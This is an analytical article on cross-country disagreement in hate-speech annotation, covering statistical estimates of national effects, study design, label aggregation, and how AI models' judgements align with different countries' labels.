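The two countries disagree about both memes but are equally strict overall, so the country share is zero. Detecting the disagreement requires a country-by-item term, which allows for a country being unusually strict or lenient about a particular item. Without that term, these differences are counted in the leftover part, together with annotators' momentary lapses and personal quirks.

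Saakyan and colleagues quote a possible example from D3CODE, a complaint that the Roman Catholic Church is taking decades to "wise up". Among raters from countries that emphasise self-expression to a similar degree, none of the eight from secular countries found it offensive, but all five from more traditional countries did.

Saakyan's team looked for more such items by sorting countries into four groups based on their World Values Survey answers. In D3CODE, 485 of 4,453 comments (10.9%) were probably offensive to the majority in just one group. Some of these results will be due to chance because each group had only a few votes per comment. Under a stricter cutoff, the rate across all the datasets fell to about 3%.

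Differences in average strictness probably explain some of the 485 as well, because a strict group will often be the only one to object to a borderline comment. Traditional countries that emphasise economic and physical security were the only group to object to 289 of the comments. But one of the other three groups objected alone to each of the remaining 196, which a single strict group can't explain.

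### Disagreement beyond the random baseline

The random-group baseline is how often panels of five disagree when researchers form them without regard to nationality. Subtracting it from the disagreement between two countries gives the excess disagreement, which can also be used to estimate the effect of country. The table shows this excess, calculated from the results of Bui and colleagues for 300 memes and Lee and colleagues for 1,580 posts.

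| Countries | Items | Disagreements | Random groups | Excess | Excess as a share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and India | memes | 97 | 63 | 34 | 35% |
| Average pair | memes | 78 | 63 | 15 | 19% |
| US and Germany | memes | 66 | 63 | 3 | 5% |
| Singapore and South Africa | posts | 411 | 300 | 111 | 27% |
| Average pair | posts | 335 | 300 | 35 | 10% |
| Australia and UK | posts | 258 | 300 | −42 | none |

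The US and Indian groups disagree on about 34 more memes than random groups would. This estimate is imprecise because the number for random groups varies by chance, often between 52 and 74 memes, which would put the excess between 23 and 45.

Bicultural annotators attributed 84.6% of disagreements, or about 82 memes, to culture, which is far above even the top of that range. Part of the gap may come from the leading question they answered, but the two figures could differ this much even if all of their explanations were correct.

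Suppose that 45% of Americans and 65% of Indians would call a certain meme hateful. If five people from each country label it by majority vote, the two panels will disagree 55% of the time. If 55% of people in each country called it hateful, the panels would still disagree 48% of the time. A bicultural annotator would be right to describe the difference in opinion whenever the labels differ, but that difference adds only seven percentage points to the rate of disagreement.

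The 82 memes are the ones where someone could name a cultural difference, and the 34 are the extra disagreements that appear when votes are grouped by country. Neither figure counts the disagreements caused by culture alone, and there is no such count for memes like the one above.

The baseline is also imperfect because disagreements between the random groups already include some national differences, which is why the excess for Australia and the UK is negative.

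Two panels from the same country would be a better comparison, but neither team recruited them. We can roughly estimate how often such panels would disagree from Krippendorff's alpha within each country. Under a simple model of how opinions vary from meme to meme, two American panels would disagree on about 16% of the memes and two Indian panels on about 18%. That is around 50 memes instead of 63. By this estimate, the US and Indian panels disagreed on about 45 more memes than two panels from the same country would, which is nearly half of their disagreements.

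### Strictness or particular memes

The direction of the disagreements helps to show whether Indian annotators are stricter in general or object to different memes, which the excess alone can't do. The hate rates of 60% in India and 51% in the US imply that about 62 of the 97 disputed memes were labeled hate speech only in India and about 35 only in the US.

If Indians were simply stricter and chance played no part, the Indian panels would have labelled as hateful every meme that the American panels did, plus 27 more.

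Chance complicates this because its effect can't simply be added to the effect of strictness. If half the people in each country would call a meme hateful, panels from the two countries will disagree about it half the time, and each panel is equally likely to be the one that objects. If Indians are stricter and 60% of them would call it hateful, the panels will still disagree half the time, but the Indian panel will be the one that objects in about two thirds of those disagreements.

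The table applies the same reasoning to all 300 memes, again with a simple model of how opinions vary.

| | Hate speech only in India | Hate speech only in the US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter Indians, no chance | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Chance, equal strictness | 32 | 32 | 63 |
| Chance and stricter Indians | 46 | 19 | 65 |
| Actual labels | 62 | 35 | 97 |

Indians' stricter threshold explains why they were more often the ones who labelled a disputed meme hateful, but it adds only about two disagreements to the total. The labels contain about 16 more disagreements in each direction than chance and strictness together would produce. These roughly 32 extra disagreements are the best evidence that Indians and Americans object to different memes, though translation errors and batches of memes that happened to go to unusually strict or lenient annotators could each account for a few.

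The published figures for the memes also allow a rough estimate of the share that D3CODE's decomposition leaves out. Alpha averages 0.43 within countries and, judging from the random-group figure, would be only about 0.33 between people from different countries. The difference suggests that country accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance in individual votes. Less than one percentage point of that comes from some countries being stricter on average, so nearly all of it comes from countries disagreeing about particular memes.

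By the same calculation, country accounts for only 1% to 3% of the disagreement in CREHate. The effect may be smaller there because the annotators shared a language and came from more similar cultures.

Average strictness differs between countries in CREHate, although adding cultural zones did not improve Saakyan and colleagues' model. Those zones put Singapore and South Africa together. In their alternative grouping, Singapore is its own group, and its annotators had about 32% higher odds of choosing "hate" than annotators in secular countries that emphasise self-expression. The cultural zones also became significant once the model included age, gender and ethnicity.

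### Differences between the groups of annotators

All of these calculations assume that the annotators differ only in nationality. Singapore is the clearest problem, because Lee and colleagues recruited annotators through Tictag only there. If Tictag's users are unusually strict, their strictness will look like a national difference, and the data can't rule this out.

Recruiting annotators from different sites doesn't always lead to different labels, though. The American annotators came from Mechanical Turk and the British ones from Prolific, and the Americans were much older. The two groups' labels still agreed slightly more often than those of random groups.

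In CREHate, Saakyan's model shows no clear difference between age groups, but women were somewhat more likely than men to choose "hate". Lee's team found significant differences by education, race and gender as well as by country. Education is harder to rule out as an explanation in the meme study, where the share of annotators with a degree roughly follows the hate rate.

| Country | In their twenties | Bachelor's degree or higher | Memes labelled hate speech |
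|---|---|---|---|
| US | 29% | 54% | 51% |
| Mexico | 74% | 71% | 55% |
| Germany | 64% | 61% | 59% |
| India | 61% | 94% | 60% |
| China | 60% | 93% | 63% |

With five countries, such a pattern could easily be a coincidence. But it means education could explain part of the difference in average strictness between, say, the US and China.

Neither age nor education fits the pattern of disagreement between countries. The German and Indian annotators were about the same age, yet they disagreed almost as often as the Americans and Indians. The Germans and Americans differed a lot in age but agreed more than any other pair. Education differed as much between the Germans and Chinese as between the Germans and Indians, but of these two pairs, only the Germans and Indians disagreed more often than random groups.

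Residence also can't explain why India differs from Germany when China does not, because Bui and colleagues relaxed their residence rule for both India and China. Moving abroad may change people's judgements less than one might expect. In PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated conversations with chatbots, Saakyan and colleagues found that country of birth predicted safety ratings slightly better than country of residence.

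Groups can also appear to disagree because they labelled different items. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets of harmful language and found that an apparent effect of religion in one of them came from how the comments were distributed. Hindu annotators tended to rate comments with many slang words and misspellings as not hateful, but more Hindus happened to have received those comments. Something similar could happen in the meme study, where annotators worked through fixed batches.

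### Why the Chinese results conflict

An average from one study may reveal little about a country. Chinese annotators were the strictest on the memes but the most lenient in D3CODE, where they averaged below 0.6 while those from Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina all averaged above 1.2. The two results can't both reflect a fixed national level of strictness.

The Chinese raters' low ratings are unlikely to be due to chance. D3CODE had 176 Chinese raters, enough to estimate their average to within about 0.1 points if they were a random sample of the people the study could have recruited. Their average was at least 0.4 points below the overall average.

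Davani and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reflect Chinese norms of language or an unusual group of raters, two thirds of whom were between 30 and 50. Age alone doesn't explain much. In one of Saakyan's models, people of that age rated comments about 0.2 points lower than people under 30, at least in the model's reference countries. An effect of that size would lower China's average by only about 0.06 points.

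The attention checks may be more important, because they used only harmless comments. A careless rater who clicked "not offensive at all" every time would pass, while one who called everything offensive would fail. If careless, lenient raters were more common in the Chinese group, they would have pulled its average down. There is no direct evidence that they were, but the Chinese data were odd in another way. Moral values explained more of the difference between regions when Davani's team excluded those data.

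Raters in the two studies also judged different things. A Chinese reader could find a rude English comment fairly mild and still think that a meme demeans a group. The D3CODE comments were in English, a foreign language for most of the Chinese participants, while the meme captions were in Mandarin. A swear word may have less force in a foreign language.

Finally, the Chinese annotators in the meme study were an unusual group. About 60% had a master's degree or a doctorate, compared with 17% of the Americans, and some may have lived outside China. So neither study seems to show how strict people in China are. The evidence for India is better because the two studies agree, despite using different tasks and languages.

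### A study that could separate country from the rest

Recent studies use better statistical methods than comparing majority labels, but none directly measures how much of the disagreement comes from countries reacting differently to particular items. Saakyan's models include terms for people, items and culture, but not for the interaction between culture and item.

Maurer and colleagues tested whether annotators' characteristics, including country, change how people respond to features of a text such as its length or its number of abusive words. About 40% of the effects they found in D3CODE were interactions between such word counts and annotators' characteristics. They could not let the effects of text features vary freely from person to person, because the model became too complex to run.

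They also split the D3CODE annotators at random into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. For example, Egyptians responded differently to abusive words in one half but not in the other. Some of these effects may still be real, since a weak effect can reach the cutoff in one half and miss it in the other. But a pattern found in one group of annotators needs checking in another.

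A study designed to measure the effect of country would use a model like this:

vote = overall average + country + person + meme + country-by-meme + leftover

Researchers could make a first attempt with CREHate, which has at least five votes per country on every post. With so few votes per post, the model could estimate how much countries differ across all the posts, but it couldn't identify which posts account for the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 65% on one chosen meme, researchers would need about 93 annotators from each country.

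A reasonable compromise would be to collect 25 votes per country on each of 300 memes. With five countries, that makes 37,500 votes, slightly fewer than CREHate has. But estimating how much countries vary in average strictness would take more countries, since the usual minimum is six groups, according to Saakyan's team.

A pilot could show where to spend the money. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes the method for tests of language models. Researchers estimate each source of variance in a small study, then divide it by the number of people, items or repetitions in the design they are considering. For a country's average strictness, the calculation is roughly:

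uncertainty = person variance ÷ people + country-by-meme variance ÷ memes + leftover variance ÷ votes

If most of the uncertainty comes from the first part, extra memes won't help much, and the study needs more people.

The researchers could then look for the memes that annotators label differently across countries. Similarly, *Rating the Raters* (2026) finds that language models rate hate speech differently from humans overall, then adds a term for each combination of model and survey item to find which items account for the difference. Five countries and 300 memes would give 1,500 combinations, and about 75 would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. A second group of annotators should therefore label the memes that stand out.

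How researchers recruit people and distribute the memes matters as much as the model. Each annotator should receive a random selection of memes instead of a fixed batch. Researchers should recruit from two websites in every country, because comparing the two panels would provide the baseline that existing studies lack. Some annotators should rate offensiveness as well as hate speech. If the same Chinese annotators were strict about hate speech and lenient about offensiveness, the difference in task would explain the conflicting results better than differences between the annotators.

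Comparing the panels within a country would also show whether differences between countries come from nationality or recruitment. If Singaporeans recruited through Tictag disagreed with those recruited through Prolific as often as Singaporeans disagree with Australians, nationality would be a poor explanation for Singapore's unusual labels. But if the two Singaporean panels agreed closely and both differed from the Australians on the same posts, recruitment could not explain the gap.

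## What to do with labels that differ by country

When annotators in two countries label a meme differently, people using the labels can try to remove the difference or keep it. If a bad translation caused the difference, keeping both labels preserves a mistake. If it comes from different values in the two countries, no correction will remove it, and choosing a single label means overriding one country's values.

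### A treatment for each cause

| Cause | Treatment | Evidence that it was the right one |
|---|---|---|
| The translation changed the caption | Correct the caption and collect votes from new people | Bilingual annotators now label both versions alike |
| The rule is vague | Settle the case in the guidelines and relabel | Annotators within each country agree more |
| Annotators lack background | Add a short factual note | Votes change mainly where people lacked the knowledge |
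| The vote was close or careless | Collect more votes | A second panel gives the same result |
| Values differ | Keep each country's label and its vote share | The gap remains after the other treatments |

Translation should come first, because every later vote depends on the caption. Researchers should also relabel some memes on which the countries agreed. If they relabel only the disputed ones, the countries will come to agree on some by chance, and the treatment will look more effective than it was.

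### The Cologne meme, step by step

The meme "just in time for new year in cologne", which only the German annotators labelled as hate speech, could go through these steps. The figures below are invented and assume that 100 new people in each country label each version.

| Version | "Hate speech" votes in Germany | In India | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Corrected Hindi caption | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
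| Clearer rule added | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| Background note added | 85% | 65% | 20 points |

A translator first checks that "just in time" still sounds eager in Hindi, not just punctual. The researchers then clarify the guidelines. The UN definition names nationality and ethnicity but not refugee status, so the guidelines need to state whether refugees count as a group. They should also state whether blaming a whole group for a crime demeans it. Finally, the note gives the facts about the assaults and the blame placed on refugees, but leaves out what Germans think of the joke.

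With 100 people per group, chance can shift the result by about 12 points between versions, so only the 35-point rise after the note is clear evidence of a cause. That rise suggests that most of the original gap came from missing knowledge. The remaining 20-point gap is too large to attribute to chance and may reflect different values.

Most people in both countries now vote "hate speech", so this meme no longer needs separate labels, although the vote shares are worth keeping. If the share of Indian annotators voting "hate speech" had stayed at 30% among those who could explain the joke, separate labels would have been better.

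The company still has to decide which Indian figure to use. The 30% figure is for people who see the meme without a note, so it better estimates how many users in India would object. The 65% figure is better for judging whether the meme attacks refugees, because those annotators know what it refers to.

### Own views or a fixed rule

Clarifying a rule makes sense only if annotators are supposed to apply one. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the researchers' rule, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher who studies attitudes needs the first approach, while a company that trains a filter on its content policy needs the second. Röttger and colleagues argue that when a dataset's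 creators choose neither, its labels don't capture a range of opinions or reflect one consistently.

They tested the difference by dividing 60 annotators at random into three groups, each of which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
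| The same question | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The values imply that chance alone would produce about 67% agreement in the first two groups, so their raw percentages make agreement look stronger than it is.

The short definition did not make people agree more, and the two groups without detailed guidelines disagreed about mostly the same posts. The annotators in both cross-country studies also had only a definition and some examples, so they were probably giving mostly their own views. Their labels are therefore well suited to comparing countries but less suitable for training a filter, because no one has decided which rule the filter should apply.

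Annotators can agree closely while following a bad rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever writes the rule may disregard the views of marginalised people who had no part in the process. No set of rules covers every case either, not even the 300 pages of moderator guidelines that leaked from Facebook in 2021. The experiment did not compare countries, so it can't show how much detailed guidelines would reduce the differences between Indian and American labels.

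To survey people's own views in a way that represents a population, researchers need dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each item. One study that Röttger's team cites had 641 annotators but only 15 posts. A company could combine the approaches by surveying views on a small set of memes in each country, using the results to write its rules, and then training annotators to apply them.

### The border between hateful and offensive

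*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where annotators disagree in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", so they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive.

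That is a lot more than the roughly 18% of disagreements that would have been of this kind if annotators had picked labels at random, in about the proportions found in the dataset. The researchers' significance test instead supports the claim that annotators disagree most often about posts with the majority label "offensive" (67.9%, compared with 50.5% for hate speech and 35.5% for normal). This is partly because "offensive" lies between the other two labels, so people can confuse it with either.

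The annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decision. Among pairs who chose different labels on these border posts, 58% shared more than half of their highlighted words. They mostly noticed the same words, so careless reading is a poor explanation for the disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that people set the threshold for hate at different points, but the dataset lacks the information about annotators needed to link those thresholds to culture. In their workshop abstract, they attribute the disagreement to different values, which the data can't establish.

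These disagreements don't matter to a platform that removes both hateful and offensive posts, but they matter a lot in studies with only two labels, because someone who finds a meme nasty but short of hate speech chooses the same label as someone who finds it harmless. Muhumuza's team recommends a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5. If Americans mostly gave a disputed meme 3 and Indians gave it 4, the countries would be much closer than opposite labels suggest.

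### What each kind of label loses

Suppose the German panel votes 4–1 that the Cologne meme is hate speech, and panels in the other four countries each vote 4–1 that it isn't. Researchers can turn these 25 votes into labels in several ways.

| Method | Result for the meme | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One majority label | Not hate speech | The fact that most Germans object |
| Country labels | Hate speech in Germany only | The dissenters in each country and how close the votes were |
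| Overall vote proportion | 32% hate speech | Where the objections come from |
| Vote proportion by country | 80% in Germany, 20% elsewhere | Which people object within each country |
| Individual-level model | A prediction for each annotator | Simplicity, since it needs many labels per person and someone must still turn the predictions into a decision |

Proportions keep more information than majority labels, but five votes give only a rough estimate. Four of five annotators objecting is compatible with anything from about 30% to nearly 100% of the population objecting.

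Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping only items on which all annotators agree. In *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) found that this removes the harder examples from a set of Turkish tweets, and that disputed tweets can improve a model if researchers treat them carefully. They compared several ways of combining votes, including taking the strictest or the most lenient label.

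Based on the published hate rates, a filter would remove at least 74% of the 300 memes if it blocked every meme labeled hateful in at least one of the five countries, but at most 41% if it blocked only those labeled hateful in all five.

### Training models on disagreement

Training a model on more of the annotators' votes, rather than only the majority label, doesn't necessarily make it better. Muhumuza's team trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, on HateXplain. One learned from majority labels and another from vote proportions. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a prediction. All three versions matched the majority label on 80% to 83% of the posts with unanimous votes but on only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones.

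The researchers conclude that changes in training can't solve the problem and that the labels have to change. Their test can't quite show this, because it treats the majority label as correct even on posts with a two-to-one vote, where the annotators themselves match the majority only 67% of the time. A model of individual annotators should also predict the dissenter's vote, but averaging its outputs discards that prediction, as the researchers acknowledge.

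The model with separate outputs had one advantage, which was lower confidence when it was wrong about a border post. Its confidence averaged 50% in those cases, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels. A platform could send its low-confidence posts to a human moderator, though this model was also the least accurate of the three on disputed posts.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports similarly modest results for sexism in several Arabic dialects. Training on vote proportions or individual votes had more effect on which comments the models got right than on how closely they matched the annotators overall. Asking large language models for a vote count worked no better than asking for a yes or no.

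Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, try to predict individual votes in CREHate from the annotators' backgrounds. Their "hate subspace" method has five steps:

1. List every combination of a person's characteristics, such as "American", "Christian" and "American Christian woman".
2. Build a table of how people with each combination labelled each post.
3. Compress the table into a short list of numbers for each combination and each post.
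4. Represent each person as a weighted sum of the numbers for their combinations.
5. Give these numbers and the post's text to a classifier, which predicts the person's vote.

The method predicted 77.4% of the votes correctly, compared with 76.4% for the best alternative, a BERT model that had the same background information. The gain would probably be smaller for a new post, because the post's numbers come from votes that nobody has cast yet. Without those numbers, accuracy was 76.8%. Small gains make sense if country accounts for only 1% to 3% of the disagreement in CREHate, as the rough calculation above suggested.

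It is also unclear whether the method learned anything about culture. Cai and Zafarani tested it with the phrase "these disgusting", followed by either "female" or "male". If it had learned group loyalties, it should have predicted higher scores from women than from men when the insult targeted women, and lower scores when it targeted men. It predicted higher scores from women both times, so it may have learned only that women are stricter raters.

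### Should each country have its own label?

The main argument for country labels is that people should live under standards they recognise. Any shared label will go against some people's judgment. If the meme study had used the majority of the five country labels, the result would have differed from a given country's own label on about 16% of the memes on average, compared with 26% if it had used another country's label.

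How offensive a word is can also depend on the country. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paki", a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in the UK. A filter that treats the word the same everywhere will make mistakes in at least one of those countries.

The main objection is that a country's majority may share the prejudice the filter is meant to catch. Dehghan's team describes an example from earlier research in which seven people judge the statement "women should just stay in the kitchen". Four men find it inoffensive, while one man and two women find it offensive, so the majority label is "not offensive". The majority on a national panel can outvote a religious or ethnic minority in the same way. A filter trained on such labels would fail to protect that minority in the country where the minority probably needs protection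 most.

A global label also reflects a majority view, and a small national minority has even less influence over it. But outsiders sometimes lack the local prejudice. The Australian and British panels labelled the complaint about Malays as hate speech when the Singaporean panel did not. So although global labels have the same weakness, country labels are still not safe.

A more practical response is to give the targeted group its own say. Researchers can publish a separate label from its members, or use jury learning, a 2022 method that predicts how a chosen mix of people would vote. This makes the majority's influence visible, but someone has to choose the mix, which is a political decision. Collecting these labels also means asking people to read abuse about their own group. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that such work requires fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental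 health support. Members of a group may also be more lenient than outsiders, so using their labels won't always lead to more protection.

Platforms could also set a minimum standard for every country and let local labels decide the rest. An eight-country survey that Röttger and colleagues cite gives this some support. People in all eight countries saw support for mass murder or human trafficking as very harmful, but they differed widely over sexually explicit language. But a minimum that covers only such extreme cases wouldn't help with everyday contempt for a minority, like the complaint about Malays. To cover that, the platform would have to overrule some national majorities.

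The objection applies more strongly to using country labels to decide what stays online than to collecting them. A moderator can learn from the labels that most Germans object to a meme, or that Muslims in India object while Hindus don't, and still apply a rule that protects both groups.

### Which countries' labels AI models match

Companies can also ask a general-purpose AI model to judge posts directly, without training it on anyone's labels. The model's answers will still match some countries' labels better than others. In 2024, Bui and colleagues gave five vision-language models the memes in five languages, with and without the caption typed out, for 50 settings in total. The models' answers matched the US labels best in 42 settings and the Indian labels worst in 30.

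Even GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, matched slightly fewer of the Indian labels on the English memes than a panel of five Americans did (63% compared with 67%).

Part of the US advantage could arise because American annotators agreed with each other most, and consistent labels are easier to match. Lee and colleagues checked this using only the English posts on which all five annotators from a country agreed. GPT-4 still matched 95% of these labels for the US and 87% for Singapore, so consistency is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But three of the five models they tested matched British labels best overall, so the bias on English posts was not always towards the US.

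These scores are out of date, because developers have replaced the models several times. Cai and Zafarani later tested GPT-5 on CREHate, and it correctly predicted 71.1% of individual votes without any training on the dataset. That figure can't be compared with GPT-4's 80.6% for US labels, because one person's vote is harder to predict than a majority label. Nobody appears to have published how often the current leading models agree with each country's labels in either dataset, so it isn't known whether they still favour the US labels.

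### Asking a model to take someone's point of view

Naming the country in the prompt did not help in either cross-country study. More recent work on other characteristics suggests that this is a general weakness of the method. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) asked 23 openly available models to rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. With no further instructions, the models came closest to the ratings of white and college-educated annotators.

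The researchers then told the models to answer as a person of a particular gender, age, race or education level. This brought the models' answers closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. One comment complained about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. When told to answer as a woman, a Llama model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Two of the four women who rated the comment had chosen that rating, but one had chosen "very offensive".

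Even accurate information about a group is a weak guide to what one member thinks, and other tests of putting such information in prompts found mixed effects. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) found that giving a model a persona improved its classification of hate speech but did not make it match real people with the same background. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) added annotators' demographic details to the prompts of three models on two datasets, and performance fell in five of the six tests.

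Demographic details were more useful when Cai and Zafarani trained models to use them selectively. Their method predicts an annotator's label from the text alone, then adjusts for the annotator's background mainly when that prediction is uncertain. The benefit was small on one dataset and somewhat larger on the other, where annotators disagreed about more comments. None of this research compared countries, so the results might differ for a model trained to use nationality.

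### Prompt language, examples and translation

In the meme study, prompting models in the local language did little to reproduce national differences in labels. German prompts raised GPT-4o's agreement with German labels by 0.3 points and lowered Qwen2-VL's by 0.7. Hindi prompts raised Qwen2-VL's agreement with Indian labels by 5.1 points, but its agreement with German, Mexican and Chinese labels rose by at least as much. The Hindi prompts seem to have helped the model judge Hindi memes in general, without bringing it closer to Indian annotators in particular.

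In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that local prompts and examples helped in tests on memes originally made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. The effect of prompt language is less consistent than their summary suggests. The table shows average macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each label equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model | English prompt | Local prompt | English prompt with examples | Local prompt with examples |
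|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese version) | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Without examples, local prompts lowered the score for four of the six models. Wang's team found that they made GPT-4o-mini give too much weight to individual sensitive words, even in harmless or sarcastic memes. When the local prompts included one example of each label, chosen by native speakers, every model improved, though Gemini barely did. Some of the improvement may come from learning how the dataset's creators used the labels, which is useful but different from understanding a culture.

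The two studies also measure different things. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model matches the single set of labels that comes with each collection of local memes, while Bui's team tested whether it can distinguish one country's judgement of a meme from another's. A local prompt could help with the first task, by making a dialect easier to understand, without helping with the second.

Translating the memes first made results worse. One Arabic caption literally reads "You made me hate girls", an exaggerated complaint from a lovers' quarrel, but the model classified the English translation as hatred of women. Wang's team also translated the captions but left the original text in the images, so the models received two languages at once, which may explain part of the overall drop.

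### Training on local labels

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, had a clearer effect. Bui's team trained Qwen2-VL 7B, a small vision-language model, separately on each country's labels. They trained on two thirds of the memes and tested on the remaining third, rotating the thirds until they had tested every meme. The last column of the table is an average calculated from their results.

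| Labels used for testing | Before training | Trained on the same country's labels | Trained on another country's labels (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 67.4% | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| Germany | 67.2% | 74.1% | 71.9% |
| Mexico | 68.2% | 72.3% | 71.0% |
| India | 62.3% | 69.4% | 67.6% |
| China | 65.3% | 71.9% | 70.0% |

The model trained on a country's own labels did best in all five cases, which would be unlikely if the labels carried no national information. But accuracy rose by about six points on average with the country's own labels and about four with another country's, so most of the gain did not depend on the country. For India, training on Chinese labels worked almost as well as training on Indian ones (68.8% and 69.4%), a difference of about two memes. The model probably learned much more about the task and these image templates than about each country's judgement.

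Training data from elsewhere can also make a model worse. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained a language model on hate speech datasets in 14 languages. When they combined all the data, the model's F1 score (out of 100) rose from 96 to 98 for English but fell from 80 to 64 for Persian and from 78 to 62 for Malay.

In another test, the researchers used equal amounts of data from every language, including nearly all the Persian training data. Persian still reached only 67, so large English datasets crowding out the others can't be the whole explanation. Combining smaller groups of languages that had worked well together raised scores by about three points on average. Bokaei and colleagues found that linguistic similarity best predicted which languages help each other, and they offered shared culture only as a hypothesis. Each dataset also has its own topics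 and definition of hate, so a poor match between two languages may come from differences between their labelling projects.

### Where the training data comes from

Good local data is easier to find for some countries than others. Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. All of those available in 2016 were in English, but by 2023 the English share had fallen to 39% as researchers created more datasets in Arabic and other languages.

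Within English, the balance between countries is worse. The researchers used profiles and location tags to locate the users who wrote the tweets in the datasets, and found that most lived in the US or UK. India, Nigeria and Pakistan had far fewer of these users relative to their numbers of English speakers. This is mostly because of Twitter's user base, whose distribution across countries almost exactly matched that of the English datasets (a correlation of 0.99). The exact shares are uncertain because the researchers could locate the users behind only 8% of the posts in the English datasets.

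Tonneau and colleagues expect filters to make two kinds of mistake in countries with little data. A filter may miss local hate speech, such as attacks on the Fulani, an ethnic group often targeted in Nigeria, because it has seen few examples. It may also remove harmless posts because they contain a word that is offensive somewhere else. The imbalance in data between countries is a plausible reason why models match British and American labels best, though neither Bui's nor Lee's team tested that explanation.

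Knowing where posts were written isn't enough to tell whose judgement the labels reflect. None of the English datasets in the survey reported both where the posts came from and where the annotators lived. In one widely used set of English tweets, 48% of the crowdworkers were from Venezuela. Tonneau and colleagues recommend collecting posts from a named country and hiring annotators from the same place. Developers could then choose training data for a particular country.
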